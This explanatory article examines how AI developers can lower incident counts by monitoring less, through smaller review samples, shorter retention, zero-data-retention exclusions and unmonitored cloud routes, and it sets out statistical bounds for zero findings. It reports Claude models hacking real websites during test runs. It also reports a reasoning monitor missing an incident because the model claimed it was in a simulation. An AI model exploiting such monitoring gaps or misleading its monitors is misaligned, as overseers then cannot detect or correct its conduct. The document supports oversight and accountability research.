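# Strategic ignorance through reduced monitoring of deployed AI systems

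## What is strategic ignorance about a deployed AI system?

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to obtain available information because having it would harm the chooser's interests. A company that has released an AI system can do this by recording less of the system's use, keeping records for a shorter time, or paying fewer people to read them. The number of safety problems it finds will then tend to fall even if the system behaves exactly as before.

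In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a chat assistant that handles a million conversations a month, and promises customers fewer than 30 confirmed safety incidents per million conversations. In March, its reviewers read 20,000 randomly chosen conversations and confirm 40 incidents, such as the assistant giving someone a workable plan for fraud. In April, the developer halves the reviewers' hours, and they read 10,000 conversations and confirm 20 incidents. The developer missed its target in March and met it in April, even though the assistant had not changed and reviewers found an incident in one of every 500 conversations they read in both months. The April figure is lower only because the reviewers read fewer conversations while the developer still divided by the full million, including the 990,000 that nobody read.

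### Monitoring, safety indicators and safety cases

Monitoring a deployed system means recording, scanning and reviewing what people ask of it and what it does. A system is deployed once it is in real use, whether by customers, the public or the developer's own staff. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, uses the term "monitoring" more broadly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the agency, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and sorts measurement after release into six categories, ranging from whether the infrastructure holds up to whether the system is good for people at large. Testing before release is not enough, according to the paper, because tests mostly take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion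 that they behave differently in use.

Developers typically store all or part of the text of each interaction. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to label text, scans it for signs of trouble. The classifier may run during the conversation, when it can still block a reply, or afterwards, which developers call offline monitoring. A person or a stronger model then reviews the flagged cases and decides whether something went wrong. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed both real-time classifiers and offline monitoring among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. For its own staff's use of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed automatic offline monitoring of its coding tool and checks on proposed code changes. It cited these measures to argue that the model posed no significant risk of causing a catastrophe by acting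 on its own.

Monitoring uncovers cases of misuse when someone follows up on what it finds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. A rival with the same customers but no investigators would have had far less to publish, and a careless reader might have concluded that the rival was safer.

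A safety indicator is a number a developer tracks to show whether a system is still as safe as claimed. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives the most careful definition, which comes from work on self-driving vehicles. It requires a measured quantity, a threshold to compare it with, and a specific safety claim that the comparison helps to test. For example, a camera's 1% rate of missed detections becomes a safety indicator only when engineers have worked out how many misses the whole vehicle can tolerate. In the invented case, the metric is confirmed incidents per million conversations, the threshold is 30, and the claim is that the assistant seldom helps with fraud.

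Such claims belong to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and AI developers have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The indicator is meant to keep the evidence current. If it crosses the threshold, the claim attached to it has failed, and the developer has to revise the argument or the system.

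In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out that a claim can be false while its indicator still looks fine, because an indicator catches only some of the ways the claim can fail. They then examine the weak points of using these indicators for automated vehicles, but they don't challenge the dependability of the data collection, which they consider less uncertain than the rest. That may be fair for cars, since a serious crash leaves wreckage and an insurance claim whatever the car's software reported. But a conversation in which an AI assistant helped plan a fraud may leave no trace outside the developer's own logs, and the developer decides how much of those logs to keep and read. Data collection may therefore be the least secure part of a safety argument for AI assistants.

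Feakins and colleagues make the related criticism that too many of the AI safety cases developers and researchers now sketch present a system as safe because the developer could not find problems with it at release. They contrast this with aerospace, where a system is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. The more a safety case relies on the developer having found no problems, the more its strength depends on how hard the developer looked.

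### Strategic ignorance and willful blindness

The sociologist Linsey McGoey told the magazine New Humanist that she brought the phrase "strategic ignorance" into sociology in 2007. In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), she argues that ignorance can be a "productive asset" because it helps institutions command resources, deny liability after a crisis and claim expertise when outcomes are hard to predict. She therefore disputes the assumption that knowledge is always a source of power and ignorance always a handicap. Her main case is Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. She found that physicians, regulators and the manufacturer competed to show that they had known the least in the dispute over its licensing in the United States.

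*How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* (Van Portfliet and Fanchini, 2023) quotes McGoey's definition of strategic ignorance, which begins with "practices of obfuscation and deliberate insulation from unsettling information". A developer can deliberately insulate itself by reducing monitoring so that incident figures are never produced, whereas obfuscation means obscuring figures it already has.

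American law has a narrower concept for similar conduct. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, had bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha hired an attorney to check whether its own product infringed any patent, but did not tell him about the copying. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote an opinion letter reporting no infringement, and Pentalpha began selling the fryer. The liability at issue required knowledge of infringement, and Pentalpha argued that it had not known of the patent.

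The Court held that willful blindness could stand in for knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Willful blindness is distinct from recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which is not knowing of a risk one should have known about. The Court also rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk because it required no active effort to stay ignorant.

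Much strategic ignorance would not meet this demanding standard. Suppose the developer in the invented case had no particular suspicion about its assistant and cut the reviews because it liked having a low count. It avoided available information because that information might have hurt, which is strategic ignorance, but it did not believe that any specific wrong was highly probable. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, objected to the doctrine for a different reason. He wrote that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that how blameworthy it is may depend on a person's reasons for staying blind. His example was a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying under oath. A developer that declines to read its users' conversations may also have reasons that deserve consideration.

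### Other reasons for the same gap

A thin record is not by itself evidence of strategic ignorance. The practitioners Rao and colleagues consulted named cost, privacy, a shortage of qualified staff and competitive pressure as obstacles to monitoring, and any of these could explain the April figures.

Some monitoring gaps are unintended. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting originally intended for internal testing had switched off the flagging of suspect conversations along with the blocking. This was an unnoticed blind spot, and Anthropic's conduct after finding it fits that description, since the company searched the conversations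 it had stored and disclosed the lapse in its next risk report.

An honest economy is a gap in monitoring that the developer deliberately accepts to save money. For example, a small firm might sell an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Each task leaves a transcript of several hundred pages, and the firm pays people to read one transcript in 200 because reading more would cost more than the product earns. The example is plausible, since participants in the NIST workshops singled out lengthy agent tasks as a strain on resources. This counts as honest economy because the firm would buy a cheap, reliable transcript scanner if one came on the market.

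A sincere privacy promise can leave a larger gap in a developer's records. For example, a hospital group might use a model to summarise patient notes on condition that the developer keeps neither the notes nor the summaries after processing, an arrangement called zero data retention. The developer then has no record of what its model did for that customer. It made the promise before it knew what the records would contain, and it gives up reassuring evidence as well as damaging evidence.

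Concealment differs from not looking because the developer already has the facts. If reviewers confirm 40 incidents and the company publishes 20, it still has records of the other 20, which a leak, a court order or a competent auditor can reveal. Van Portfliet and Fanchini count secrets and denials as forms of strategic ignorance. For monitoring, it is better to keep them separate, because a developer that never looked has no records to disclose.

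Real cases will mix these. In *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022) treat willfulness as a matter of degree that shifts over time. They accept that some ignoring is unavoidable and even useful, because no one at work can attend to everything. A firm or an engineer can end up ignorant without setting out to be. The firm might cut reviews to save money and not restore them when the money returns, because by then managers have grown used to the good numbers. The engineer might notice a blind spot and decide that reporting it is somebody else's job.

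### Evidence of motive

An outsider trying to show that the April cut was strategic could look first at cost. If the conversations were already on the developer's servers and an automated scan would have cost a few hundred dollars, saving money is a poor explanation for not running one. A second consideration is how the missing information would have affected the developer. Here it would have shown a second month above the promised limit, and in other settings it might have triggered a legal duty that begins only when a company knows of a problem. The outsider could also point to the timing, since the cut came directly after a bad result.

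The Global-Tech record has the same pattern. Pentalpha knew it had copied its design and could have told its attorney so in one sentence, but it kept silent and got a valuable letter clearing the design. The Court could think of no motive for the silence except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability".

Few cases will be this clear. Even in the invented one, the company may have reduced the reviewers' hours as part of general budget cuts, since many companies start a new budget year in April. Those who made the decision may not have written down their real reason, or may have had several. Essén and Alvesson (2026), in *Juggling ambiguity in sustained ignoring work*, note that earlier research traces the avoidance of knowledge to fear of liability, damaged relationships, discomfort and anxiety. Most of these motives leave no written record. Responsibility may also be divided. In a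 study of HIV clinics, Heimer (2012), in *Inert facts and the illusion of knowledge*, described people who used the division of labour as a pretext for keeping awkward facts apart. A developer's finance team can set the review budget while its lawyers set the retention period and its engineers choose what to log, and each decision will have a respectable explanation.

Research on the subject also has a selection problem. Van Portfliet and Fanchini observe that people who are suppressing knowledge are unlikely to discuss it in interviews, and that by the time a case is public, the researcher is studying an exposed secret. McGoey told New Humanist that the most successful examples are never detected, so no one knows how common the practice is. Outsiders have to rely on circumstantial evidence, as Kennedy said juries usually do when they must judge a state of mind.

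The April count can be judged without settling these questions. Suppose four developers each read 10,000 conversations out of a million and confirm 20 incidents. The first is limited by a faulty setting, the second by a shortage of money, and the third by promises to its customers, while the fourth would rather not know. If their reviewers chose conversations in the same way and were equally good at spotting trouble, the four counts support the same conclusion about the conversations that were read, and each developer leaves 990,000 unexamined. The first developer's innocence does not make its assistant any safer. Proof of the fourth developer's bad motive would be some evidence of what it expected to find in the unread conversations, but would not establish what they contained.

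## Which choices reduce what a developer can see?

The reviewers in the invented case found an incident in one of every 500 conversations they read, so the full million conversations probably contained about 2,000 incidents. A developer can publish a count of 25 without hiding any of them, because some go uncounted at every stage between a user's request and the final figure.

### From request to count

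In March and April the reviewers read conversations chosen at random. Large providers more often use software to pick out suspicious conversations, so suppose the developer switches to that. In one of the 2,000 incidents, a user asks the assistant for a fake invoice and a plan for getting a company's accounts department to pay it.

If the real-time classifier detects the fraud and blocks the reply, the exchange is an attempt rather than an incident. In this example, the classifier misses the fraud and the assistant answers. The developer's servers then log the exchange, unless the user came through a customer whose content the developer has agreed not to keep. If such customers account for a quarter of the 2,000 incidents, 1,500 remain in the logs.

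Later, a slower, more thorough classifier scans the log. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence, in which AI providers screen quickly during the exchange, analyze flagged interactions more heavily afterwards, and periodically scan accumulated logs for failures that the quick screening missed. Suppose the scan marks 900 of the 1,500 as suspicious. The developer sends only the 300 with the highest scores to human reviewers, who have time for 100.

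A reviewer who opens the fake-invoice conversation must decide whether the user was a fraudster or, say, someone writing a training course for accounts staff. The account's earlier conversations might show which, but the developer may have deleted them. Suppose the reviewers confirm 80 of the 100 and leave the rest unresolved. The 80 conversations come from 25 accounts, and the developer counts each account as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, so the developer has broken no accepted rule. Its published rate is 25 per million, within the promised limit of 30.

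Real monitoring systems can filter material in several stages before an employee sees it. For OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft first uses classifiers to label prompts and replies by type and severity of harm. Software then scores each customer's pattern of use based on the volume and severity of harmful content and on signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. Microsoft may sample the flagged material for review, and by default another AI model does the reviewing. An employee reads the material only in some cases, for instance when the automated reviewer is not confident enough. Microsoft does not disclose the sampled fraction or the confidence threshold, so a customer could not tell if either changed.

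Developers learn about some incidents from complaints. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents at generative AI cloud services. The share could be much lower for misuse. Customers quickly notice when a service breaks, but someone who gets useful help planning a fraud has no reason to report it.

### Blocking and recording

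A filter can stop harm and still leave the developer with nothing to study afterwards. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no text but can still check it as it passes through. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary ZDR option for eligible business customers of its most capable generally available models. The option changes only how data is stored and reviewed, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run on all traffic. Microsoft's access rules also separate filtering from monitoring. A customer needs approval to turn off the content filters and makes a separate request to modify abuse monitoring.

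A developer that does not keep conversations loses the means of finding its safety classifiers' mistakes. Under its ZDR agreements, Anthropic still keeps the classifiers' results, so it can count how often they flagged a conversation. But it cannot tell from the results alone whether a flag was justified or whether an unflagged conversation was harmful. To find harmful conversations that the classifiers missed, someone has to recheck the unflagged ones with a better classifier or a human reader, which requires the text.

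Developers can also miss harm that is spread over several requests. OpenAI says that its existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention evaluate interactions individually. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack. A filter that judges one exchange at a time would probably let them all through. In 2026 this problem led Anthropic to require 30 days of data retention from business customers using its strongest models. OpenAI began testing a way to look for patterns without keeping the text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

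### Reviewing a smaller sample

When a developer shrinks the random sample of conversations it reviews, it finds fewer cases of every kind of harm, and rare kinds are the first to disappear from the record. If reviewers read a fraction *f* of all conversations, their chance of seeing at least one of *k* cases is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. In the invented case, reviewers read 2% of conversations in March and 1% in April. Fraud, with 2,000 cases a month, would turn up at either rate. A harm with five cases a month, such as advice on poisoning someone, would have had about a 10% chance of appearing in the March sample and 5% in April.

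Raising the score at which a flag reaches a human reviewer removes the least certain cases from the queue and leaves the blatant ones. Under Microsoft's scoring, a careful user who makes one mildly worded request would drop out of the queue long before someone who tries the same crude trick fifty times. New kinds of misuse would probably drop out early too, because developers train classifiers largely on the kinds they already know.

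Raising the threshold for flagging conversations can even make the monitoring look better. Suppose reviewers used to receive 100 flagged conversations and confirm 40, and after the change they receive 40 and confirm 30. Their confirmation rate has risen from 40% to 75%, which a manager could easily mistake for progress, but ten real cases have gone unread. There can still be a good reason for the change. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts create significant extra work for the people who must check them, and a team with too many false alarms may do better work on a shorter queue.

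Both kinds of cut leave the conversations and their scores in the log, so the developer can still read what it skipped for as long as it keeps the log.

### Keeping records for a shorter time

A shorter retention window limits that second look. OpenAI and Anthropic keep API traffic for up to 30 days by default, while Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for prompts and responses sent directly to its Gemini API. (An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.)

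When a developer keeps logs for less time, it first loses the records of harms that are discovered slowly. Someone who pays a fake invoice may not discover it until the company's accounts are audited, after the developer has deleted the conversation that produced it. Slow campaigns also become harder to recognise. If a person sends one request every two weeks for twelve weeks, seven in all, a 30-day log never holds more than three of them at once, and a seven-day log never holds more than one.

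Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* makes a similar argument for keeping data. According to the document, classifiers can detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. It also mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. An attacker could finish that in an hour, so even a short retention period might be enough to catch it.

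Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets longer retention limits of two years for conversations that its classifiers flag as violations and seven years for the classifiers' scores. The text that remains after the first month is therefore largely what the classifiers recognised as harmful at the time. A developer can use this text to follow up known offenders, but if it builds a better classifier a year later, it cannot run the new classifier on conversations that the old one did not flag.

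Storing conversations for a long time helped Anthropic after its contractor lapse. If the company had deleted them after 30 days, it could have searched only the last month of a gap that lasted nearly a year.

### Excluding content from inspection

A developer can also agree to leave some customers' content out of its monitoring records. For example, OpenAI's published controls for its API describe both the default and the exceptions.

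By default, OpenAI logs API use to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI separately stores data that a feature needs to work, which it calls application state. An example is a response that the customer's software will retrieve later.

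OpenAI's customers can apply for one of two controls. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) does the same and also overrides any request from the customer's software to store responses from the two main text services. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI can therefore keep a response on its servers for 30 days as application state, even though it has agreed not to use its usual means of checking it. Even under ZDR, some features that do not support it, such as saved conversations, may still store data.

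Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on OpenAI's API, and a bank customer uses it to prepare the fake invoice. OpenAI logs the exchange by default, so an investigator can look it up if a complaint arrives three weeks later. With either control, OpenAI's automated systems can check the exchange as it happens, but the investigator will find no prompt or response in the abuse log. OpenAI would still have account details and usage statistics, which show that the bank used the service but not what anyone did with it.

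OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for manual review, even under ZDR. It also reserves the right to withdraw either control from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI can therefore resume reviewing a customer's content once it has grounds for concern, but the earlier exchanges that might have supplied those grounds are no longer in the log.

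Such exclusions tend to go to customers with sensitive data or a closer commercial relationship with the developer. Microsoft offers modified monitoring for highly sensitive or confidential data, but warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in certain programmes are eligible. Google exempts business customers from prompt logging by default for most of its own models if their contract is a Cloud Master Agreement rather than the standard online terms. Harms specific to sensitive work are therefore likely to be among the first that developers stop seeing. A misleading summary of a patient's notes or a client's legal file could do serious damage, yet a developer's incident records might consist mostly of misuse by the public and by small firms.

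Choosing where data is stored can have the same effect. OpenAI lets API customers choose a storage region, but for any region outside the United States they must first get approval for the abuse-monitoring controls. In most of these regions, including Japan, India, Canada and the United Kingdom, they must use Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR; in Europe two further arrangements are available. A Japanese retailer that only wants its data to stay in Japan would have to accept an exclusion, even if it had no objection to OpenAI keeping its prompts in the ordinary logs. A Japanese company that doesn't ask for local storage can keep the default. But if many do ask, a chart of incidents by region would show fewer in Japan whether or not the model behaved better there.

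### Leaving a channel without instruments

The last choice is to let people use a model through a route that the developer does not monitor. The gap can be as small as one feature (OpenAI lists no abuse-monitoring retention for speech transcription and translation) or as large as a whole cloud service. Either way, the developer misses the harms typical of that route. If programmers mostly use an unmonitored coding tool, for example, the developer will learn little about what its model does to their files. Billing may still record this use, and if the developer then divides its incidents by total use, the unmonitored traffic makes the incident rate look lower.

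Partner clouds are the most important case, because many businesses get AI models from Microsoft, Google or Amazon rather than from the developer. Microsoft states that prompts and responses for the models it sells directly on Azure, including OpenAI's, are not available to the model's developer. If Microsoft finds that someone on Azure has used an OpenAI model for fraud, OpenAI can count the case only if Microsoft reports it to OpenAI.

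Which company handles customers' data depends on the product as well as the cloud. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor for Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. For Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using many companies' models, the processor is Amazon. Two Amazon customers could therefore use the same Claude model while Anthropic holds one customer's logs and Amazon holds the other's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that on Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock, Anthropic runs the models itself and reviews the content its safety systems flag.

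A developer's access to data from its models on a cloud platform can change within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Bedrock customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5. For earlier Claude models, the data had stayed within Amazon's systems. By November, AWS's *Data retention* described the sharing option as a legacy setting with no effect, and Amazon's own staff had taken over the human review that Anthropic requires. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon does not share the retained data with model developers.

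The table gives the standard arrangements as the companies document them, leaving aside special agreements.

| Route | Who keeps prompts and responses | Who looks for abuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft, for flagged content selected for human review | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | Amazon |
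| Newer GPT models on Google Cloud | Google, all traffic, up to 30 days | Google and OpenAI |
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic, up to 30 days, or two years if flagged | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic, on Azure servers if the customer chooses Azure hosting | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS, all traffic, up to 30 days | Amazon |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | AWS keeps nothing | Amazon, by automated means |
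| Claude Fable on Google Cloud (Google-managed) | Google, all traffic, up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic |
| Gemini API | Google, 55 days | Google |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Google, suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | Google |

Google tells customers that Anthropic requires them to share their Claude Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Customers cannot tell from these two accounts whether Anthropic could investigate an incident in Google's cloud.

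OpenAI says that customers who use either of its controls are responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers log their activity on at least a 30-day rolling basis. Relying on customers in this way could work well for the bank, which knows its own customers and has good reason to stop any who commit fraud. It is much weaker protection when the developer's customer is committing the fraud.

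Sidhu and colleagues conclude that, with responsibility divided in this way, no single organisation can observe every sign of harm. A criminal could split a fraud between Anthropic's API and Bedrock, and neither Anthropic nor Amazon would have the whole sequence in its logs, so each might reasonably judge its own half harmless.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gets no record of how the model is used, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The developer may learn how many people downloaded the file, but not what they asked the model or how it replied. The developer also can't block uses of the model, since whoever runs it decides whether to add a filter. A cloud company that hosts the model could keep logs, but AWS exempts OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models from the log retention it applies to OpenAI's other models.

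When users run a model from downloaded weights, the developer can only look for traces of its use elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, explicitly provide for tracing a model's outputs back to their source. NVIDIA's method is to embed watermarks, which are hidden marks that software can detect. A watermark can help show which model wrote a fake invoice once somebody has found the invoice, but the developer still can't tell from it how many others there are. If a developer moved half its users from its API to downloadable weights, it would record roughly half as many incidents even if every user behaved as before.

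## What does a low incident count prove when little is examined?

A simple formula predicts how far a developer's incident count will fall when it examines less, as the developer in the invented case did in April. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations in a month, and 100 of them are incidents. The developer examines a random quarter of the conversations, which will include about 25 of the incidents. Its monitoring catches 60% of the incidents in the conversations it examines, so it should find about 15.

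The general formula multiplies four quantities:

expected count = *N* × *p* × *c* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of interactions, *p* is the true incident rate (1 in 100,000 in this example), *c* is coverage and *s* is sensitivity. If the developer cuts coverage from 25% to 0.2%, the expected count falls from 15 to 0.12, or roughly one counted incident every eight months, while *p* stays the same. The inputs to this and later calculations are illustrative, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic sampled some of its internal API traffic at 0.2%.

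The share of incidents a developer finds equals coverage times sensitivity, so halving its reviewers' sensitivity loses as many findings as halving what they read. In the fake-invoice example, the developer confirmed 80 of 2,000 incidents, or 4%.

The formula assumes that the developer picks conversations at random, that its monitoring catches every kind of incident equally well, and that nobody confirms a false alarm. The first assumption is often wrong, because developers usually direct reviewers to suspicious conversations. If a classifier picks out the riskiest 0.2% of traffic and that slice contains half of all incidents, monitoring will catch 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of incidents. With random selection, the developer would have to examine half of its traffic to do as well. But it can only know that the slice contains half of the incidents if it has also looked for incidents outside it.

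### When reviewers find nothing

A developer that finds no incidents still needs to know how many there could have been. Doctors have a rule of thumb for this, because surgeons often report a series of operations with no deaths. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to a medical audience in 1983.

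If each operation carries a risk *p*, the chance that *n* independent operations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rule gives the largest risk that would produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can be 95% confident that the risk of death is at most about 1 in 100.

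For a monitored AI system, *n* should be the number of conversations in which an incident would have come to light. That is *N* × *c* × *s* rather than *N*, so after zero findings:

upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 / (*N* × *c* × *s*)

Suppose there are 10 million conversations, 0.2% of them are examined, and the examination detects 60% of the incidents in that sample. The denominator is then 12,000, and the true rate could be as high as 1 in 4,000, which would mean 2,500 incidents across all conversations. If 25% were examined instead, the denominator would be 1.5 million and there could be up to 20 incidents.

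Multiplying the bound by *N* gives 3/(*c* × *s*) for the number of incidents, so the volume of traffic cancels out. A developer that advertises zero incidents in 10 million conversations after examining 0.2% of them has only as much evidence as if it had checked 12,000 conversations without missing any incidents. To show that there were fewer than 300 incidents in the 10 million (30 per million), it would need to examine about 1.7% of the conversations and find none.

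The bound is a worst case, not an estimate. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the study. The smaller series had higher bounds, but their patients were not necessarily in more danger. Similarly, a system with 0.2% coverage is not necessarily 125 times as dangerous as one with 25%. If its developer raises coverage to 25% and again finds nothing, the bound will fall from 2,500 to 20 even though the system has not changed.

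Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that an estimate should also use what people knew beforehand. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, none of 167 patients reacts badly to a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. Winkler and colleagues start from a belief centred on that known risk, and their best estimate for the new agent is 0.022%.

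An outsider can reason about an AI system in the same way. Suppose that, from experience with a similar model, the outsider expects about 100 incidents but is very unsure of the number (an exponential distribution with a mean of 100). If the developer finds none, the expected number becomes 1/(1/100 + *c* × *s*). With 25% coverage it drops to about 6, but with 0.2% coverage it drops only to 89. When the developer examines so little, the outsider's estimate changes little and depends heavily on the starting belief. Winkler and colleagues show that supposedly neutral starting beliefs give conflicting answers when the count is zero.

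The rule of three also requires independent observations. Conversations from one account are seldom independent, since a person who commits fraud once with an assistant is likely to try again. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with a similar problem in children who received several applications of varnish. With no adverse events in the data, the researchers could not estimate how strongly they would cluster within individual children, so they calculated the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. The usual correction multiplies the bound by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of observations per cluster and *r* is the correlation. If the developer with 25% coverage examines an average of ten conversations per account, its bound of 20 incidents rises to 110 at a correlation of 0.5 and 200 at 1.

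### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Finding no incidents is reassuring to the extent that a developer with an unsafe system would probably have found some. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The developer is certain to find no incidents if none occurred, and has a (1 − *c* × *s*)^100 chance of finding none if 100 occurred.

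With 0.2% coverage, that chance is 0.9988^100, or about 89%. The likelihood ratio in favour of no incidents is 1/0.89, or about 1.1. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now assign a 53% probability to no incidents. The table shows the results for other levels of coverage, with sensitivity kept at 60%.

| Coverage | Incidents still possible after zero findings | Chance of missing all of 100 incidents | Likelihood ratio for 0 incidents against 100 |
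|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,500 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 500 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 100 | 5% | 21 |
| 25% | 20 | 1 in 11 million | 11 million |

At low coverage, the ratio is close to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the expected count, which is the number of incidents the developer would find on average if there had been 100. With 5% coverage, the expected count is three, so finding none is strong evidence against there having been 100. With 0.2% coverage, it is 0.12, so finding none is likely whether or not there were 100.

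The strength of the evidence also depends on how many incidents one is trying to rule out. If there had been 10,000 incidents, even a developer with 0.2% coverage should have found about 12, so a clean record would be excellent evidence against a problem on that scale. Thin monitoring can therefore rule out widespread fraud, but a hundred cases would still be entirely possible. Even much higher coverage would not rule out a single catastrophic event, because a developer that examines 25% of its traffic would still miss a lone incident 85% of the time.

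Medical researchers face the same issue when a trial report says a drug had no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Complaints from the public are a poor substitute for this information. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance on medicines advises against using rates of spontaneous reports to classify how common a side effect is. A developer that relies on user complaints does not know what share of incidents users report, so it has no figure to use in place of *c* × *s*.

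Anthropic has argued that its monitoring would probably have revealed severe and widespread misbehaviour by its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether the company would have noticed. He points to about 141,000 test runs in which Claude had unintended access to the internet, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered the problem only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Mowshowitz's objection is a good one, because a known miss is evidence about *c* × *s*, and outsiders should give less credit to clean records from the same monitoring.

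Sensitivity can also differ sharply between kinds of incident. Anthropic later tested some new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the incidents it had found. They caught all of them except the one that worried the company most, which involved Claude Mythos 5. They missed it because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this.

Suppose that the model misdescribes its situation in a fifth of incidents, and that monitoring catches none of these but 75% of the rest. Average sensitivity is then 60%, as in the table, but zero findings put no limit on the number of undetectable incidents. A developer needs to measure *s* separately for each kind of incident, which it can do by placing known cases in the monitored stream (seeded tests).

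Anthropic's last and widest search gives a rough idea of what better evidence for a count of zero looks like. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. Because the search covered so much and caught every known case, the absence of a fifth incident that severe is informative. Still, a method that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. The four cases were also an easier test if Anthropic designed the search with them in mind.

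### Comparing two periods

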